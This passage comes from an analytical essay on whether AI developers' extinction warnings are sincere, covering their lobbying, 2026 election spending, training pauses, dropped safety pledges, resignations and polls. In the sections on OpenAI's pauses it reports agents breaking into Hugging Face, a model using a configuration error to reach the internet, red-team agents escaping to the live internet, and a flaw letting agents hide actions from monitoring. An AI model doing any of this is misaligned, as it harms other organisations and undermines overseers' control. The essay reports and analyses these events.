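The companies' lobbying is a better guide to what they want than their essays. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials over the draft AI Act. The draft put strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classed as high-risk. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that general-purpose systems would fall into that class. In September the company sent officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could put it to high-risk uses.

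The paper opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI also wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. Perrigo quotes a campaigner who said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." This does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goals.

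By the time the documents came out, Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. In May 2023 he had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful systems. This contrasts with OpenAI's paper less starkly than it seems to, because the company wrote the paper eight months earlier, before releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued, fairly, that the same model can write poems or screen job applicants, and that only the second use needs strict rules. But in the same month that he asked the Senate for new regulation, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, which was close to becoming law. He soon withdrew the threat.

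The airlines Stigler described wanted a regulator to keep competitors out, while OpenAI wanted lighter duties for itself. That is also regulatory capture, but a more ordinary form, and a company can pursue it without frightening the public.

### California's SB 1047

A California bill on catastrophic AI risk forced the companies to take sides. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with backing from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had published the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing mass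 deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

The threshold exempted nearly every start-up, so the bill would have done little to protect large companies from small ones. It would mainly have burdened companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in California. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules instead. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. The bill posed a particular difficulty for Meta, which publishes its models' weights and cannot control what other people do with the copies. Two former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed.

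In July, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. The legislature made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk, whose company would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers also supported it.

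Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Its limit to the largest and most expensive models protected start-ups, but he objected that it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

If the large companies had been using fear to get expensive rules, this was their chance, but most of them fought it. The episode fits a simpler explanation, that companies readily support regulation in general but object to rules that would bind them. Anthropic's part in it is more awkward for Amodei now, because in 2024 his company asked California to remove powers to act before harm occurred, and in November 2026 he asked Congress for a power to halt dangerous models. Amodei would say that AI has become much more dangerous since 2024, while Sacks would say that Anthropic has more to protect because it has become one of the two leading developers. Both changes have happened, so the reversal doesn't show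 which of them changed Amodei's position.

### State laws or one federal law

OpenAI then moved away from Altman's proposal for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. That August the company asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which was milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, and became law. Amodei also publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. In December 2025 both companies said they supported New York's new safety law and called for federal legislation.

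By September 2026 the companies disagreed about what a federal law should contain. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

A weak federal law can be very valuable to a developer if it replaces stronger state laws. Start-ups might welcome it too, since they would have fewer rules to follow. Anyone who looks only for laws that hurt small companies will therefore miss such a law.

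Several of the largest technology companies preferred no new regulator. The Hindustan Times article reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk spoke to Donald Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. At about the same time, Musk publicly backed the direction of Amodei's first essay. He could have liked the idea while disliking this plan, but his private intervention had more effect than his public support.

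### Money in the 2026 elections

The dispute over state laws became expensive in the midterm elections of November 2026. By then, AI developers, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

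Leading the Future, the best-funded network, started in August 2025. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, although its global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive it. The network wants a single national approach to AI regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim more bluntly as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

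Public First, the rival network, favours stricter oversight. Its associated non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. This restricts the group less than it may seem, because it can use Anthropic's money for its other work and keep more of its other donations for campaigns.

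The totals below are mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors from AI | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
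| Spent on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for the US House and lost the Democratic primary in June. OpenAI had expressed support for his law six months earlier, but its president, Greg Brockman, was a main donor to the group trying to defeat him. Many OpenAI employees were furious, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. In November he signed the essay in which he and Altman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The two positions are technically compatible, since the essay did not ask for a law, but a voter who had heard only about the essay would have been misled about Brockman's political spending.

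Both networks mostly avoided talking about AI. One advertisement for a Utah Republican simply quoted Trump's praise of her. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) traces this method to the cryptocurrency industry, which used it successfully in 2024. It also reports that Meta set aside another $65 million for state-level contests.

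Some donors got poor value for their money. Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of them held safe seats, so the total overstates its success. It and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Her figures combine the two industries, so they are weak evidence about AI money alone. The donors also gave to politicians in other ways. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans.

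Leading the Future looks like an ordinary industry campaign against regulation, and its best-known donors, apart from Brockman, do not warn of extinction. Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because a company might fund Public First either because it sincerely wanted safety laws or because it wanted to burden its rivals. The money was not much of a sacrifice, since $40 million is about 0.004% of Anthropic's value, which Campaign Legal Center puts at close to $1 trillion. But it did help people who want binding rules. Public First supported Scott Wiener's successful campaign for Congress, two years after Anthropic declined to back his bill without changes.

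### Distraction from present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction whoever makes them. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing ones, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, creating synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and concentrating power in a few companies. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* later that year, and the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

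The argument depends on attention being scarce. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on software that wrongly rejects job applicants or benefit claims. The companies would gain from that shift in attention, because nobody can sue them over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. An opinion piece in Flux adds that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from AI companies than dealing with immediate harms. OpenAI's record in Europe gives this some support. Altman was warning about superintelligence in 2023, after his company had sought lighter obligations for existing systems, including some uses in hiring and education.

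If the charge is right, people who hear about extinction should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

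Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the third experiment they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

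One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, a few striking results are likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

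The study's experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about biased software in the minutes that follow. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from them that the distraction claim is untrue. Participants could rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so covering one danger can leave less room for others. The experiments also did not test whether it matters that a chief executive gives the warning.

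Politicians' choices are closer to what the critics had in mind. In the month before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes and other present harms. If warnings of catastrophe had crowded out those subjects, the opposite result would have been more likely. Worries about catastrophe and about present harms have also begun to reinforce each other in elections. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia in November 2026, complained in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own product could end humanity. He used the warnings against the people who had issued them, in a campaign season when data centres and inequality were also major issues.

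### Sincerity, benefit and truth

In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because new limits on advertising would make it harder for them to take customers from the leading brand. They may well have been right about who would benefit, but cigarettes caused cancer regardless of Philip Morris's motives.

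Arguments about AI executives often merge three questions: whether the speaker believes what he says, whether he gains by saying it, and whether it is true. Private emails and internal documents could help answer the first. The second depends on customers, investors and the details of proposed laws, and the third requires examining the AI systems themselves. People regularly use evidence on one question as if it settled another. Altman's 2015 post suggests that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong and can profit from their beliefs. Sacks's point about fixed costs concerns the second question, and Amodei could believe every word of his plan and still gain from it.

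If a company gains from warning of catastrophe, its warning is weaker evidence of danger. The warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when the danger was small than when it was great. That is possible, since a company with a disappointing product might need hype the most, but it is hard to believe of 2026, when the warnings grew louder after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. So even if all of Sacks's accusations are true, they give no reason to think that AI is safe. Someone who accepts them should ignore what the executives say about extinction and judge the risk from other evidence, such as the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the views of researchers who don't work for the AI companies.

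## What developers have given up to match their warnings

People who distrust AI executives' warnings often look instead at what the executives' companies do. A company that gives up a lot to act on its warning provides better evidence of sincerity than another written warning would. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying.

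The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which asks how employers can identify able applicants when they can't observe ability. Suppose graduates earn $50,000 more than other people. A degree costs an able student $30,000 in money and effort, and a less able student $70,000 because he finds the work harder. Only able students will take degrees, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. If the less able student's cost fell to $40,000, both would enrol and employers would learn nothing from a degree. A signal therefore has to cost the people it is meant to exclude more than they would gain from it, and a high price alone doesn't guarantee that.

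Suppose two AI companies are each considering a pause that would cost $3 billion in lost sales and bring $1 billion in goodwill. The first believes its own warnings and values the added safety at $2.5 billion, so it would gain $0.5 billion overall by pausing. The second does not believe its warnings and would lose $2 billion. If the pause cost only $0.8 billion, both would pause, and if it cost $4 billion, neither would. So a company may pause at low cost without believing its warnings, or refuse a costly pause despite being worried.

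Whether a sacrifice is real depends on whether a company that did not believe its own warning would have done the same. Such a company might still pause to avoid lawsuits, protect its secrets, fix a faulty product or improve its image.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

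OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and the company then fixed the weaknesses they had found.

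Outsiders can confirm some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that Brotli's developers have since published a record of it. The testing was evidently real, but no outsider has checked what was given up by pausing.

These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, because almost any company would stop its systems after they had broken into someone else's, since a repeat would bring lawsuits and angry customers. The hold on the largest training run is somewhat stronger evidence. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before going ahead, whereas a company worried only about break-ins could have restarted once its network was secure. But the extra caution lasted only weeks.

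OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Four days later, according to The Indian Express, its representative Morgan Dwyer told the New York City Council that developers should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. It is unclear whether OpenAI had met that standard. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its live products, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

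OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had planned to release the model in October, so it presumably lost some sales, though it could still sell the previous version. Outsiders can't tell how close the model was to being ready. It did not reliably stay within the limits people set for it, and businesses don't want an agent like that either, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might well have held it back as unfinished.

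### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's largest recent sacrifice was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company would use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft.

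Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Such engineers are scarce, so Anthropic may lose more from the transfers than from the delay. The transfers would also be hard to fake, since the staff supposedly moved would know if they hadn't been.

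The delay itself is harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. AI companies also postpone models for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Amodei would not say when Claude Opus 3.5 would come out, though Anthropic had planned it for that year, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason. If the next model is late, outsiders will not be able to tell whether caution or a technical problem delayed it.

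Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is one good reason to believe that the company did postpone something. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month, which seems to be the same delay. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic moved some date, but notes that the company still controls both dates.

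The prospectus also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic delayed the model for publicity before selling its shares. It lists the delay as a risk to revenue, which would be an unusual way to advertise, and Amodei wrote his essay after the sale had raised $81 billion. But Anthropic gave investors a narrower reason for the delay than Amodei gave the public. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company told investors it wanted to prevent the theft of its weights and intellectual property. Any business would protect its most valuable asset, whether or not it feared human extinction. The time spent on alignment is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the time spent on security, and Anthropic has not said how it divides the six weeks between them.

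Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Little of that gain may have come from the essay. Funds that track MSCI's global share indexes had to buy the stock by that day's close, and The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before. But investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. If they rewarded it, even an insincere company would have had a reason to do the same.

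### How much six weeks is worth

Anthropic depends heavily on new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If Anthropic released a new model six weeks late, it would lose only part of that revenue, because it could keep selling its existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the company's value. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and did not return.

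Amodei instead compared the delay with the gaps between developers. He called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half of its lead. He said American developers are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. These comparisons probably overstate the loss, because OpenAI, the obvious American rival, had recently stopped some of its own training for a total of 25 days and shelved a model.

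The delay looks smaller when compared with the pace of progress. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, it would make more progress than in the previous year. Anthropic has postponed only one training run and can carry on with other work.

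Anthropic has also kept releasing models. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. Besides delaying a training run, it has now paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches reports a narrower pause, covering only some newer models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Pausing releases is a more visible sacrifice than delaying a training run, but a company might do it simply to avoid blame for its customers' crimes.

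Some of Anthropic's earlier delays may have been a bigger sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company held back Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking skills, for four months. He said this probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. The last two months of the delay were public, because Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and did not release it generally until June. But a company might have waited even without any fear of extinction, because it could expect very expensive lawsuits if it sold a powerful hacking tool to the public.

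In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that even earlier, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, at a real commercial cost. In hindsight that cost may have been enormous, because ChatGPT became the best-known AI product. But the delay's value as evidence of sincerity depends on what Anthropic expected to lose, and in mid-2022 hardly anybody knew how much a chatbot would be worth.

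### Promises that did not last

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team, the superalignment team, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Computing power is a frontier developer's scarcest resource, so giving up that much would have been evidence that OpenAI believed its own warnings, if it had kept the promise.

OpenAI apparently did not give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has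 not published figures showing how much the team received.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would have been only 2% of the total if the company's computing power had then grown tenfold. An insincere company could easily have made the same promise, because OpenAI got benefits such as good publicity and keen applicants as soon as it made the announcement, but would have to give up the computing power only later and out of public view.

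The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic said 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. This percentage is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which referred to a fixed stock of computing power rather than a single week's research. But 6% is a low share for a company whose leaders say that safety work needs time to catch up. Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much money it spends on safety research.

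In February 2026, Anthropic also withdrew what was once its most important promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

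Kaplan's reason may well be sincere. A developer that thinks its rivals are more reckless could reasonably believe that dropping out would make the world less safe. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and people had trusted the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when it became inconvenient. By removing it, Anthropic showed that it might also drop its other voluntary commitments when they become too hard to keep.

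Anthropic had already loosened the policy at least once. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had only partly done so when it released its first level-three model in May 2025. A spokesperson called the original version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Companies need to revise technical plans as they learn more, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when only the company that made the promise can change it.

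### Resignations

A resignation is easier to interpret than a corporate pause because one person makes a single decision and often visibly gives up a salary. How much people give up by resigning varies widely. Geoffrey Hinton did not give up much when he left Google in 2023, because he was 75, already successful, and said it was time to retire anyway.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused, although he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he seems to have kept his money, but he could not have known that when he refused. His willingness to take the risk strongly suggests that he believed his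 own warnings.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he probably gave up a lot, although the amount is not public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a post in which he said that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. He has since become a prominent campaigner for regulation, a role some people would want, though few would give up shares in a leading AI company to get it.

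Coxon's resignation is strong evidence about his own beliefs but much weaker evidence about his former employers' beliefs, since his account of private conversations is second-hand. He also drew a conclusion that they reject. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed, so staying at a frontier developer does not prove that someone is insincere.

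### What would be more convincing

Anthropic could start by applying its own proposals to itself. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between models, but his company will try only 14 days, and it exempts work on safety, security and alignment. A 60-day wait would be more than four times as long and much harder to explain as publicity. The public can learn little about any one company from a sacrifice that all competitors make at once, and Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Waiting alone would reveal more, though Amodei could object that competitors would overtake a company that did so.

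Developers could also let somebody else decide when a pause ends. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published its criteria. A company could name the conditions in advance and ask embedded evaluators to confirm that it had met them. To make the commitment expensive to break, it could place $10 billion with an independent trustee and forfeit the money if it restarted early. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale, so it could afford this. No frontier developer has offered anything similar.

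The safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that people who choose to build superintelligence because they can't stop the race have a duty to do everything they can to change those circumstances. He complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. A plain yes would have been only a statement and taken no computing power, but Amodei would have had good reasons to avoid it because his company was about to sell shares.

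Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. What Anthropic does in January will be a modest test of that conclusion. Because OpenAI is training again, Anthropic would give up far more than it has so far if it extended its delay by several months and let outside evaluators confirm the reason.

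## Effects of the warnings on public attention and concern

Few voters know when a developer starts or postpones a training run. They are much more likely to see a warning in a headline or a post on their phone, among other news.

Pollsters measure the effect of these warnings with several kinds of question. Awareness means having heard of the danger. Agreement means accepting a claim about it, such as the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Concern means being worried about it, and salience means how much attention the issue gets relative to others. A voter may have heard that AI could kill everyone, agree that it could, and feel worried when a pollster mentions it, but still base their vote on another issue, such as petrol prices.

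Public attention matters because agreement alone puts little pressure on politicians. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for AI regulation, cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy, whatever most people would prefer.

Pew surveyed 5,062 American adults between 28 September and 4 October 2026, a few weeks after staff and executives at the leading AI developers issued their gravest warnings so far. Half of the respondents were very concerned about AI's role in the economy (Pew Research Center, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026). But AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues when registered voters in the same survey rated how important each was to their vote, with 44% calling it very important, compared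 with 84% for the economy (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

Even the finding that 44% of voters called AI very important makes it sound more pressing than it was, because Pew let people choose as many issues as they liked. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight. AI was slightly below the average issue, which got 51%, but it was just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), so it was not an obscure issue.

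Voters have to be more selective when they answer in their own words. When Pew asked them in July what they most wanted candidates to talk about, 29% named the economy, 9% government ethics and 7% immigration, according to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026*. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that ethics came second, so at most 9% named AI. Pew did this survey before the public learned that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and the share naming AI may have risen since.

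### How many people think AI could end humanity

Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the 2023 statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used its exact wording. YouGov found in July 2023 that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, while a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40% agreement. Students at one university don't represent the wider public, but national surveys on the statement also differed. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed, 11 points below YouGov's figure for voters.

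By September 2026 pollsters were asking about the danger more directly. Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

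Both totals include many people who were only mildly worried. Politico's figure falls to 37% without those who saw only a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's falls to 38% without those who were only somewhat concerned. Nearly four in ten Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, even though such a disaster has no precedent. The two polls asked different questions, so the close match is partly luck.

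People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found more concern about human misuse, although most people worried about both. Developers warn of misuse too, but their most distinctive warning is about loss of control, which worries the public less.

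### Whether concern has risen since 2023

Politico's 63% and YouGov's 70% from three years earlier can't show a trend, because that would require both polls to ask the same question. A person can think that AI might destroy humanity without wanting that risk to be a global priority, or vice versa.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. According to its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous and the chief executives signed the extinction statement. It was 52% again in June 2026, so three more years of warnings had no visible effect on the total.

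The share was stable overall, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar divergence in concern that AI would end humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, the proportion concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and changed little among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

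Liberals and conservatives did not move in the same direction, although both could hear the warnings, which suggests that the warnings alone were not driving opinion. Many people were probably also taking cues from politicians and commentators on their own side. The split is narrower in some polls. Politico found that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party.

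### What reading a warning does

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, used before-and-after tests to try to measure how warnings affect the people who read or watch them, which a national poll can't show. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch people and gave each of them one of ten articles or videos about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

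In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. Articles and videos from outlets that participants trusted tended to have more effect. But only 50 people saw each item, so any percentage based on one group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and most of the differences between outlets could be due to chance.

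Neither summary describes a control group. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory also measured only the immediate effect, so it could not tell whether the worry lasted until the next day.

One result avoids most of these problems because participants wrote their answers before reading anything. When asked to name three events that could cause human extinction, 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. The comparison is rough because only the earlier group included Dutch people, but it suggests that awareness was already rising before the chief executives signed their statement in May. The Observatory thinks news coverage of ChatGPT may have been the reason.

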